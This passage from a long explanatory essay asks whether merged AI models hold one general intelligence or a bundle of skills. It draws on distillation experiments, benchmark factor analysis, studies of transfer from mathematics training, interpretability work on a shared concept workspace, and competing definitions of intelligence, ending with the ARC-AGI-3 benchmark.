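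With these specialists, methods using only weight arithmetic recovered 24% to 42% of the advantage, plain distillation recovered 30%, and the improved method from *Open-MOPD* recovered 69%. Liang and colleagues recovered 97% by combining weight arithmetic with distillation. They first averaged the weights of the student and all the specialists, which produced a mediocre model that had more in common with each specialist. They then distilled, using questions that a specialist got right and the original student got wrong. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) also merges before distilling, with five specialists in tasks that combine images and text.

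The 97% figure deserves some caution. The specialists started only 3.6 points ahead of the student, most of the tests are private, and the team implemented the rival methods itself. A last round of training, meant to bring general reasoning up to its specialist's level, raised it by 2.1 points but lowered business understanding and domain reasoning by almost a point each. Still, the comparison explains much of the disagreement between studies. Wu and colleagues trained their specialists with reinforcement learning alone, which tends to change a model only slightly, and even merging them by simple arithmetic worked.

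A student model can also surpass its teachers. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) taught a model with 8 billion weights from four specialists half its size. A program checked the student's answers, and the specialists were used only to strengthen certain parts of the resulting corrections, so the student never had to copy them. The student reached the specialists' level with 55% fewer updates than joint training and ended up better than all four. The 55% figure does not account for training the specialists.

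Joint training is often cheaper than training ten specialists and about as good, but large developers still have reasons to train them separately. One is that joint training is hard to balance. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a switch to distillation after joint training ran into this problem. Another is that separate teams can improve the mathematics and search specialists at the same time, and Xiaomi points out that it can add a teacher without rebuilding the rest. Drexler expected knowledge to stay in loosely connected blocks for much the same reason, although here the blocks are separate only during development and are combined in the finished model.

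### One product, one set of weights

Users cannot tell from a conversation whether a system's capabilities share one set of weights. GPT-5 looked like one system at its launch but consisted of several networks. Knowing that capabilities were trained separately doesn't settle the question either. DeepSeek-V4 offers a choice of fast and slow answers similar to GPT-5's from a single set of weights, although its abilities came from more than ten separately trained models.

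DeepSeek's mathematics and search specialists began as copies of one network that had already learned from trillions of tokens of general text, and the academic comparisons also started from general models. None of these specialists was narrow in the way a chess engine is, and "joint" and "separate" training differed only in the last stage. Because the models had most of their breadth before they branched into specialists, the experiments show that developers can reunite branches of a general model with small losses, but not that narrow systems can be combined into a general one.

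## What the capabilities of a merged model share

When a developer distils a specialist mathematics model and a specialist search model into one, the two abilities share the same weights but may still rely on unrelated computations. Researchers have looked for evidence of shared computation in test scores, the side effects of training a model on one subject, and the network's internal activity.

### One component behind many tests

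A model that does well on one test usually does well on others. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means two tests rank the models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for tests of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for tests of different types.

The psychologist Charles Spearman saw this pattern in people's test scores in 1904 and explained it by a single underlying ability, general intelligence or *g*. Researchers now usually look for such a factor with principal component analysis. Here are invented scores for four models:

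| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| D | 90 | 70 | 80 |

The analysis first puts the tests on a common scale, so that each has the same average and the same spread. It then finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model, which is the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining variation and is uncorrelated with the first. For *K* tests, the share of the variance that component *i* carries is

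share = λᵢ / K

where λᵢ is the *i*-th largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations between tests.

In this example, the first component is 0.56 × mathematics + 0.56 × programming + 0.61 × reading, and it accounts for 89% of the variance. It is close to a plain average of the three scores, and it ranks the models from A (lowest) to D (highest). The second component, 0.71 × mathematics − 0.71 × programming, accounts for the other 11%. It separates A and D, which are relatively stronger in mathematics, from B and C, which are relatively stronger in programming. A third component would account for no variance, because each model's reading score here is the average of its other two scores.

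*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) was an early analysis of real models. It covered 77 open models that had received only general training, tested on general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English. The first component, again close to an average of all the tests, explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. The second component gave most weight to mathematics and programming, and the third mainly to programming.

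Ruan and colleagues called the three components general, reasoning and programming capability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that Ruan and colleagues took the component scores directly as measures of capability, so the names are interpretations of the weights. Still, the scores let the team predict how well GPT-4 would do on tests in which a model acts as an agent, using only models weaker than GPT-3.5.

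Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* repeated the exercise in late 2025 on a larger and harder set of tests, all created in 2023 or later. The first component explained about half of the variance, and every test again had a positive weight in it. The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. Its weights were positive for tests of operating a computer or doing office tasks, and negative for tests of vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the analyst immediately recognised the pattern as "Claude". Anthropic made the five models that scored highest on this component, and OpenAI made the five that scored lowest.

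Many models had no score on some of the tests, so Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. This probably makes the scores look somewhat more orderly than they are.

The share of the first component also depends on which tests and models an analyst includes, so a drop from 80% in one study to 50% in another does not show that models became less general. Even five unrelated tests would give a first component of at least 20%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found 90% for 19 models on five well-known tests, compared with a typical 40% to 60% in people. When Krakauer grouped models by release date and used four tests, the share fell from 92% for those released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released after September 2024. He links the fall to the arrival of models specialised in reasoning. But the last group contained only four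 models, and four models cannot produce a share below 33%, whatever their scores. Krakauer says that the data cannot confirm a second factor.

The *ADELE technical blog* notes that earlier studies of language models disagreed in the same way, with one finding a single factor and another finding three.

### Why scores can rise together without a common ability

Suppose that models A to D came out a year apart, and that each year their developer had separate teams improve mathematics, programming and reading. Even if the teams shared nothing, the scores could be exactly those in the table, with a first component of 89%.

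In what Epoch AI calls the "contingent" explanation of the general component, models have many independent abilities, and developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. Benchmark scores look much the same in either case.

The contingent explanation is hard to dismiss. Developers know the benchmarks and train with them in mind, which does not happen when psychologists test a random group of people. Release dates also inflate the correlations, because models released many years apart come out in the same order on almost any test. Epoch AI gives the example of the evaluator METR's time-horizon measure, which covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. In the invented table, a comparison of only the two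 newest models shows D far ahead of C in mathematics but level with it in programming.

Computing power has a similar effect. Within each model family that Ruan and colleagues examined, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the computation used in training. Much of what the component measures is therefore how much training a model had, and more training could strengthen either one ability or many separate ones.

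The Claude pattern is some evidence for the contingent side, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and agent tasks and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI considered this weak evidence, and thought that developers' heavy spending on specialised training data was stronger. Epoch AI's later *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) confirmed the pattern across most generations of Claude up to May 2026. However, the gap in mathematics may be closing. The mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general level, though the scores don't show whether Anthropic worked harder on mathematics or whether progress elsewhere carried over.

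A better test would use a benchmark of an unusual skill that no developer has trained for. If scores on it followed the general component, that would strongly support the deep explanation. Epoch AI proposed this test but noted that outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't tell which skills are unusual for a model.

Even a factor that survived these corrections need not be one ability. Spearman's evidence for *g* was a regularity in the correlations between tests. If a general factor is all that links the tests, the correlation between tests *i* and *j* is

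rᵢⱼ = aᵢ aⱼ

where aᵢ measures how strongly test *i* depends on the factor. Every column in the table of correlations is then a multiple of every other column. Spearman found roughly this pattern and argued that only a general factor could produce it.

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, produced the same pattern with dice. Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, let the total of a set of dice stand for a pupil's score on a test. Two tests were related if they counted some of the same dice. When one test uses n₁ dice, another uses n₂, and *l* dice count towards both, the correlation between them is

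r = l / √(n₁n₂)

For tests of 20 and 21 dice with five in common, this gives 5 / √420 = 0.24.

Thomson designed ten tests that used 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted towards one test each and 36 towards several, but never more than five. He and his students threw the whole set 36 times, once for each pupil in an imaginary class. He then applied Spearman's criterion, which should be about 1 if there is a general factor, and got 1.04. Thomson calculated that it would take more than a thousand pupils to tell his correlations apart from those of a true general factor.

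For a language model, the dice could be small skills such as copying a number correctly, keeping track of brackets, recalling a date or giving an answer in the requested form. Each benchmark would draw on many of these skills, but no single skill would matter to every benchmark. This is close to Hanson's view of the brain, and it would produce a strong first component.

Thomson warned readers not to conclude "hastily and illogically" that general ability is a fiction, and he acknowledged that he had not arranged the shared dice at random. He later developed the idea into a theory in which the mind consists of many "bonds", and each test draws on a sample of them. Tredoux (2025) objects that a bond that can help with any test is already part of general ability, so the theory only divides Spearman's general factor into parts. That objection seems right about the later theory, but it does not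 apply to the 1916 dice, because each of those could affect only some of the tests.

The two possibilities predict different results when somebody improves one part of the system. If there is one general ability, strengthening it should raise every score. If there are many small, overlapping skills, practice in one subject should help only the subjects that use the same skills.

### Training on mathematics and testing on everything else

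Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 open models trained to reason. Most of the models that did well in mathematics had not made similar gains in other subjects. Training method was a better predictor of transfer than model size, design or data. Models trained by reinforcement learning carried their gains into other subjects more often than models trained to imitate worked solutions.

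To check this, the team trained copies of Alibaba's 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model on the same mathematics problems and nothing else. One copy learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger Qwen3 model. Another wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right.

| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
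| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

The two copies had similar scores in mathematics, science and planning but very different scores on the other three tests. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the programming score by 11 points without any programming practice. Imitation lowered the programming score by 8 points and the instruction-following score by 27, which is clear negative transfer.

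Some of these changes probably have little to do with ability. The untrained model scored 10.7 in planning and the trained ones over 65, a jump so large that it may partly reflect learning to give answers in a form that the marking program accepts. The team's summary measure makes such cases count heavily. It divides the average relative gain in other subjects by the average relative gain in mathematics:

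transferability = 100 × ΔR_other / ΔR_math

where ΔR is the average of (score after − score before) / score before. On tasks that need little reasoning, the model trained by reinforcement learning came out at +29 and the one trained by imitation at −41. But a test that starts at 10 can nearly triple, while one that starts at 69 cannot. The scores imply that CoQA alone supplied nearly nine-tenths of the relative gain behind the +29. On following instructions, the gain was less than one point. The fairest reading is that reinforcement learning on mathematics helped in science and programming and did no damage elsewhere.

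Huan and colleagues explain the difference by how far each method moves the model from its starting point. After reinforcement learning, the words whose probability changed most in mathematical answers included connectives such as "But" and "So". Imitation also changed the probability of many words unrelated to the task. On mathematics problems, the model's internal activity shifted by 8.5 units under reinforcement learning and 19.2 under imitation. On tasks that need little reasoning, however, the shifts were nearly equal, at 36.9 and 38.2, even though the average scores were 53 and 21. The size of the shift therefore can't be the whole explanation.

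The result matters for how developers assemble large models, because training a student on its teachers' finished answers is this kind of imitation. It may help explain why Xiaomi and DeepSeek moved to having the student generate its own answers.

The merging experiments of 2026 were consistent with this, since mathematics, science and programming reinforced one another, while skill with tools seemed more separate. Transfer between distant tasks can be negative. SIMA 2, for example, got worse at science after training on video games.

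Evans's claim that data for one use doesn't help another is therefore too strong as a general rule. For example, training on mathematics problems can improve a programming assistant. The claim is more accurate for subjects that are less closely related, but a company can't tell in advance whether data for one use will help another, because the result also depends on the training method.

Transfer is better evidence of a common mechanism than correlated scores are, because the experimenter changed one thing and kept the rest fixed, but it doesn't show what the mechanism is. Practice in mathematics might teach a model something about logic, or it might only teach it to check its work before answering, which also helps with programs and science questions. The finding about "But" and "So" fits the second possibility, as does Wu and colleagues' finding that merging made models more reliable without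 widening their range. A habit of checking is useful across these subjects, but it is much less than general intelligence.

### Whether separate networks learn the same representations

One reason to expect transfer between very different tasks is that good representations of the world may all be alike. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their internal representations grow more similar, even if one learned from pictures and another from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. If it is right, a merged model would not need separate representations of the world for images and language.

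Two networks use different numbers internally, so researchers can't compare those numbers directly. They compare relations between items instead. Suppose that one network sees photographs of animals and another reads captions for the same photographs. For the owl, the three nearest items in the first network might be the hawk, the eagle and the parrot, and in the second the hawk, the eagle and the squirrel. Two of the three match. With *k* neighbours per item, the agreement for item *i* is

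|N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / k

and the average over all items gives a score for the pair of networks. Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment, compare all the similarities among the items at once, including those between items that are far apart.

Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, questioned whether the rise in scores with model size was real. Scores can be higher by chance when the networks are larger, or when a researcher compares every layer of one network with every layer of the other and reports the best match. To estimate the effect of chance, researchers can shuffle the items, so that the owl's photograph is paired with the caption for a bicycle, and measure the score again. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) recounts that, after this correction, the rise largely disappeared in the global measures, which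 depend on how close the items are to one another, while agreement about neighbours, such as which animals are closest to an owl, still grew with size.

Gröger and colleagues therefore limited the hypothesis to local neighbourhoods and named their version after Aristotle. In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction may have removed the trend because of how it treats the best match over many layers. In their view, global convergence is neither established nor refuted.

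Other critics accept some convergence but question what it means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for it "overwhelming" but says there is no agreement on what the representations converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, and suggests that some of the similarity may come from chance correlations. It argues that a stronger version of the hypothesis would have to examine how networks use their representations in actual tasks.

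Even if the hypothesis is correct, it doesn't show that merged capabilities share a mechanism. Two networks could both represent owls as similar to hawks but use that information in unrelated ways, one to label photographs and the other to write sentences. Convergence would make it easier for tasks to share a mechanism, but researchers have to look inside a single network to find out whether they do.

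### Shared concepts inside one network

A model can use many of the same internal features for different languages. In 2025 Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The features for smallness and for opposites were largely the same in all three languages, while separate features handled the language of the answer.

Arithmetic looked more like a collection of tricks. In 2024 Nikankin and colleagues found that several language models do simple sums with what they called a "bag of heuristics". Many individual neurons each responded to a simple numerical pattern, and their combined effects produced most of the correct answers. For 226 − 68, one neuron might make results between 150 and 180 more likely, another results that end in 8, and a third results below 160. Only 158 fits all three. No part of the network carried out the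 method that children learn at school. A model can therefore be accurate over a range of problems without having one general procedure even for subtraction.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something that many tasks share. They took the idea from a neuroscience theory in which specialised brain processes work separately but can all read a small "global workspace". The team at Anthropic worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

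Their method finds a direction in the network's activity for each word in its vocabulary. Moving the activity in that direction makes the model more likely to produce the word, either at once or later in the text. For layer ℓ, they compute the average effect of a small change at token *t* on the final layer at that token and all later tokens *t′*:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here *h* is the network's vector for a token, and the average is over a thousand texts. Averaging picks out concepts that the model could talk about in many situations, whether or not it is about to mention them.

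The researchers could then swap one concept for another. Given the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and a direction for "spider" is active as it does so, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer became 6. In a Chinese version of the question about opposites, the English words "big" and "bigger" were active in the middle of the network. Replacing them with "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer from 大 (big) to 长 (long). This change shows that the model used the shared concept to produce its answer, which finding the same features active in several languages would not show on its own.

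In the experiment most directly relevant to merged capabilities, researchers used prompts that asked for France's capital, language or continent, and made the same swap from France to China in each case. The model gave China's capital, language and continent. The researchers repeated this with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words. The answer changed to the correct one for the new concept in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swap worked best for countries and worst for number words.

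A success rate of 40% is far above chance, since a wrong swap could lead to almost any word. It means that many different operations can use one representation, though the operations may still be separate. In the relational databases described earlier, hundreds of programs can read the same customer table without sharing any code. Similarly, the network could have separate routines for finding a country's capital and its language, both of which read the same representation of "France".

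The same arrangement could reconcile these results with the bag of heuristics. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in successive layers. A loose set of heuristics might compute each step, while the workspace carries the result to the next step.

The workspace is also small, usually holding about 25 active word directions and never accounting for more than 10% of the variation in the network's activity. To test how much it matters, the team built a representation of the unspoken middle step in 90 two-step questions and split it into the parts inside and outside the workspace. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the outside part, which was much larger, changed the answer in only 28%, and in 6% when the researchers prevented it from acting through the workspace.

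The researchers then suppressed the ten strongest word directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to say. With the heaviest suppression, the model's accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Its translations, analogies, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. But it could still answer multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, judge whether a review was positive, and find an answer in a passage almost as well as before. Its accuracy on mathematics problems fell less when it wrote out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

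A similar division appeared within a single skill. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. When asked to name the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. Writing Spanish and reasoning about Spanish evidently depend on partly different mechanisms, even in one set of weights.

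These experiments have limits that Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it may miss part of the workspace, and the poor results for number words could come from the method rather than the model. Most of the work concerns Anthropic's models, whose weights outsiders can't inspect, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. The paper also does not show that the other 90% or more of the activity is divided into separate modules, so two skills that keep working when the workspace is suppressed might still share a lot of machinery there.

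## Whether a bundle of skills amounts to general intelligence

Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses a small set of concepts across many tasks, but some of its skills still work without them. A sceptic can call this a bundle of skills with a few shared parts, and an optimist can call it an early stage of a general mind. They could accept every measurement and still disagree, because they have different ideas of what intelligence requires beyond a long list of skills, if anything.

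### Efficiency at learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He thinks measuring skill itself is a mistake because developers can give a program almost any particular skill, either by writing their own knowledge into it or by letting it practice almost without limit. In his view, AlphaZero's success at chess reflects its huge amount of practice more than its intelligence.

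His measure uses three quantities for each task: the relevant knowledge a system starts with, the experience it gets while learning, and how far the test goes beyond what it practised. In outline:

efficiency = difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, and the difficulty of generalising is 0.6 for both. Both started with 1 unit of relevant knowledge. The first needed 2 units of experience, so its efficiency is 0.6 / 3 = 0.2. The second needed 299 units, so its efficiency is 0.6 / 300 = 0.002. The first is a hundred times more efficient, although they play equally well. The full measure is a weighted average of such results over a chosen range of tasks.

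In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) call generalisation to novel tasks "the essence of intelligence" and contrast it with skill at tasks that one can prepare for. On this view, adding a skill to a bundle makes the bundle more intelligent only if the bundle also becomes quicker at learning the next skill.

The measure is hard to apply because nobody knows how much relevant knowledge a language model has absorbed from trillions of tokens of text. Chollet's practical answer was ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that require only the basic ideas about objects, shapes and simple physics that nearly all people share. In the first two versions, the player sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

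Developers can prepare models even for puzzles like these. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a paper from the organisation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, explains how. A model generates more puzzles in the same style, solves them and checks the solutions, and its developer trains it on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this millions of times covers the range of possible puzzles so thoroughly that the model has little left to work out. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, perhaps unintentionally. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colours ARC uses.

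A hospital that wants accurate diagnoses may not care how a system learned to make them. Chollet's distinction matters more to a buyer who does not know what the system will have to do next year.

### Doing more with less

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) also distinguishes intelligence from a collection of capabilities, but its criterion is economy of ideas. It defines emergent intelligence as the internal use of simplified concepts to solve a broad range of problems, often by drawing analogies between them. Its example is the inverse square law, by which a force falls to a quarter of its strength when the distance doubles. A physicist who understands the law for gravity can adapt it to electricity and sound.

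A pocket calculator contains many efficient procedures for arithmetic, but it cannot identify what they have in common or turn one into something new. Krakauer and colleagues observe that a gifted mathematician is not a large collection of calculators, and may be bad at sums. While a collection of capabilities does "more with more", the mathematician does "more with less" by explaining more and more with a modest set of ideas.

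The sceptics think that language models have at best shown capability, and they do not accept test scores as evidence of anything further. To persuade them, someone would have to find the simplified concept inside the network and show that the network uses it to produce its answers. The later experiments on Claude's workspace provide roughly this kind of evidence, because swapping one concept inside the network changed several kinds of answer. But many of the swaps failed, and looking up facts about a country is much simpler than applying a law from gravity to acoustics. The subtraction experiments support the sceptics, because they found many small tricks and no general procedure.

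Krakauer and colleagues also point to how people learn from instruction. Monkeys and humans can both learn by trial and error which symbols go together in two different contexts. A similar pattern of activity then forms in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. A human can form this pattern in minutes if an experimenter explains the task. In 2025 they wrote that nobody had demonstrated this in a language model. SIMA 2 later learned to use an unfamiliar tool by reading a message on the screen. This behavior looks similar, but the experiment did not test for a comparable change inside the network.

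### An archipelago of experts

Daniel Kilov, a researcher at the Australian National University, objects that most human thinking would fail this standard. Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Krakauer and colleagues reserve the word "intelligence" for solving a broad range of problems with compact ideas and analogies.
2. People seldom solve problems this way. Even experts rely mainly on large stores of patterns from their own field.
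3. Experts are nevertheless intelligent.
4. A large store of specialised patterns can therefore be intelligence, and a store that covers enough fields can be general intelligence.

He concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might be an "archipelago of experts", made of millions of specialised modules with no shared principles. One module might diagnose eye diseases while another plans deliveries and a third reads contracts. This resembles Hanson's toolkit view, except that Hanson expected each task to use many shared tools, whereas these modules share almost nothing.

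Most of the paper defends the second step. In a 1980 experiment by Gick and Holyoak, people had to work out how to destroy a stomach tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also damage healthy tissue. The solution is to send several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Participants had already read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. When the story was part of a memory exercise, only 3 of 15 found the solution.

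Experts also have trouble when a familiar task changes. Chess masters remember real positions far better than beginners, but most of this advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. Expert bridge players adapted less easily than novices to arbitrary rule changes, and expert accountants struggled more than novices to apply a tax law that replaced an old one. Radiologists are no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture.

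One of Kilov's examples is Garry Kasparov, who beat an opponent 4–0 at ordinary chess in 1998. A month later, the two played again with computers handling the tactical calculations, and they drew 3–3. Much of Kasparov's superiority had evidently come from recognising patterns and calculating quickly, which a machine could do. Kilov thinks it would be absurd to conclude that Kasparov's chess had never been intelligent.

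### Whether stored patterns explain new problems

If expertise consists of stored patterns, people should be helpless with problems they have never met, yet they often solve them. Kilov gives two explanations. In most cases, he says, the problem looks new only to an observer, and the expert has seen so many variations that one of them fits. He attributes real breakthroughs to trial and error: scientists and artists produce many ideas without knowing which are good, then keep the few that work. A scientist's most influential paper is equally likely to come at any point in the sequence of their papers, as one would expect if luck played a large part.

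Some people will have several successes by luck alone. Kilov compares this to ten thousand people each tossing a coin 20 times, and says about ten of them will get 15 or more heads. The correct number is about 207, so his argument is stronger than he realised. He also accepts that some transfer between fields is real, as with the inverse square law.

The tumour experiments are hard to reconcile with his view, however. When the researchers told participants to use the story about the general, every participant in one experiment solved the problem, and 76% in another found at least part of the solution. These people presumably had no stored routine for aiming rays at tumours. They applied an idea about armies to medicine, which they could not have done if their skills were isolated from one another. The experiments show that people often fail to notice a useful analogy but can use one when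 somebody points it out.

Trial and error also requires a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. AlphaZero could try moves freely because the rules of chess determined who had won, and Lean can similarly check whether a proof is valid. A scientist with a new idea in a new field has to decide whether it is worth a year's work before any such check is available. If no existing module covers the field, it is unclear which module would make that decision. The random timing of successes doesn't explain this either, because it concerns which ideas succeed, not how people came up with them.

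The third step of the argument is also weaker than it looks. Kasparov's skill may consist largely of patterns, but he had to learn them, and he could have learned law or carpentry instead. In Chollet's terms, intelligence lies in the process of acquiring skills, and Kilov's evidence is about the skills people have once they have learned. An archipelago of skills lacks that process if engineers must build each new one, however many it has.

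Kilov argues persuasively that a mind can be intelligent without being elegant. A general system may well rely mostly on stored patterns, as people do. But his account leaves out how a system forms new patterns, connects two of them when a task needs both, and recognises a task for which it has none.

### Minds that do not fit on one scale

All three accounts assume that it makes sense to ask whether a system has reached general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, doubt that the question has a definite answer. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of both. There are very many goals and environments, and no natural way to count them or decide which matter most.

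Someone could list task types, give each a weight and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56. Someone else with an equally reasonable list would get a very different number. Using humans as the standard doesn't remove the problem, since humans are also good at only some things. A person can't sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their head, and human skills could seem narrow if the standard were what a dolphin can do.

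They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability at some tasks with mistakes that few people would make. One strange failure is therefore weak evidence that a system lacks general intelligence. An image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, but people fall for optical illusions and nobody concludes that they lack it. One impressive success is also weak evidence that a system is generally intelligent. Language models score above the human average on IQ tests, but the tests were meant to predict other abilities in people and may not predict the same things in a machine.

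This is good advice about single results, but not all comparisons are arbitrary. If one system is at least as good as another at every task and better at some, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. Scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise together, so a single number loses less information in a comparison of two language models than in a comparison of a language model with a dolphin. Failures across many unrelated tasks would show that a system's range is limited, although one odd mistake shows little.

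### A profile of ten abilities

One way to keep the detail is to publish a profile. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each of ten abilities counts for ten points:

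| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra and geometry | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put invented words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
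| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil, and avoid making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no weighting puts GPT-4 ahead. But how close GPT-5 comes to 100% depends on the weights. If only knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted, it would score 97%. If long-term memory storage counted for half of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, it would score 32%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weightings could be reasonable, and recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

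Hendrycks and colleagues are especially concerned about what they call "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. GPT-5 could not retain what it learned from experience, but a user could get much the same effect for a while by putting an entire codebase into its prompt. Similarly, a search engine can make up for a model's unreliable recall. The researchers say these workarounds create an illusion of generality and break down when a job requires days or weeks of accumulated context.

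"A Definition of AGI" compares a mind to an engine, whose weakest part limits its power. But the paper's overall score is a sum of ten scores, so a high score in mathematics can make up for a low one in memory. If the lowest score decided the result, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero. The paper acknowledges the problem with the example of a system that scores 90% overall but is severely impaired because it has no long-term memory storage.

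This definition doesn't rule out a bundle of skills. Ten separate modules could get a full score if they worked together well enough to follow a film, which takes hearing, sight and memory at once. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights could provide the missing memory.

Borrowing from human psychology also has a drawback, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains. A test that measures memory or reasoning in people may measure something else in a machine, and a century of human results can't show whether it does. For example, a person who repeats a list of nonsense words has to hold it in mind, while a language model still has the list in its prompt.

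### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives a reason to doubt that even a very broad range of correct answers would establish general intelligence. In his thought experiment, programmers write down every sensible typed conversation that could fit in an hour. When a judge types a remark, a machine finds a conversation that starts with it and prints the next line. After the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that starts with all three lines, and so on until the hour is up.

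The judge would think the machine was intelligent. Block thought it was no more intelligent than a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking in advance. If he is right, intelligence depends partly on how a system arrives at its answers, so correct behaviour alone cannot guarantee it. That supports Krakauer and colleagues' demand for evidence from inside the network.

Nobody could build this machine. If a conversation lasts 1,000 words and only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible conversations, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Block needed to show only that the machine was possible in principle.

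Size matters for real systems, because a model with a trillion weights cannot contain a separate answer for every conversation. If it answers well across an enormous range of unforeseen questions, it must be reusing what it has learned. Correct behaviour can therefore rule out a pure lookup table in practice, but not a collection of a million tricks, each reused within its own small area. Even a small table could pass a fixed test whose questions had leaked. The most informative test would use problems that nobody could have stored and measure how much experience the system needed to solve them.

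### What players must do in ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, along these lines. It consists of small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The controls vary by game and can include up to five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both by acting and watching what changes.

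Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. To check that two games were different enough, the designers looked for a single program that could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If they found one, the games were probably too similar.

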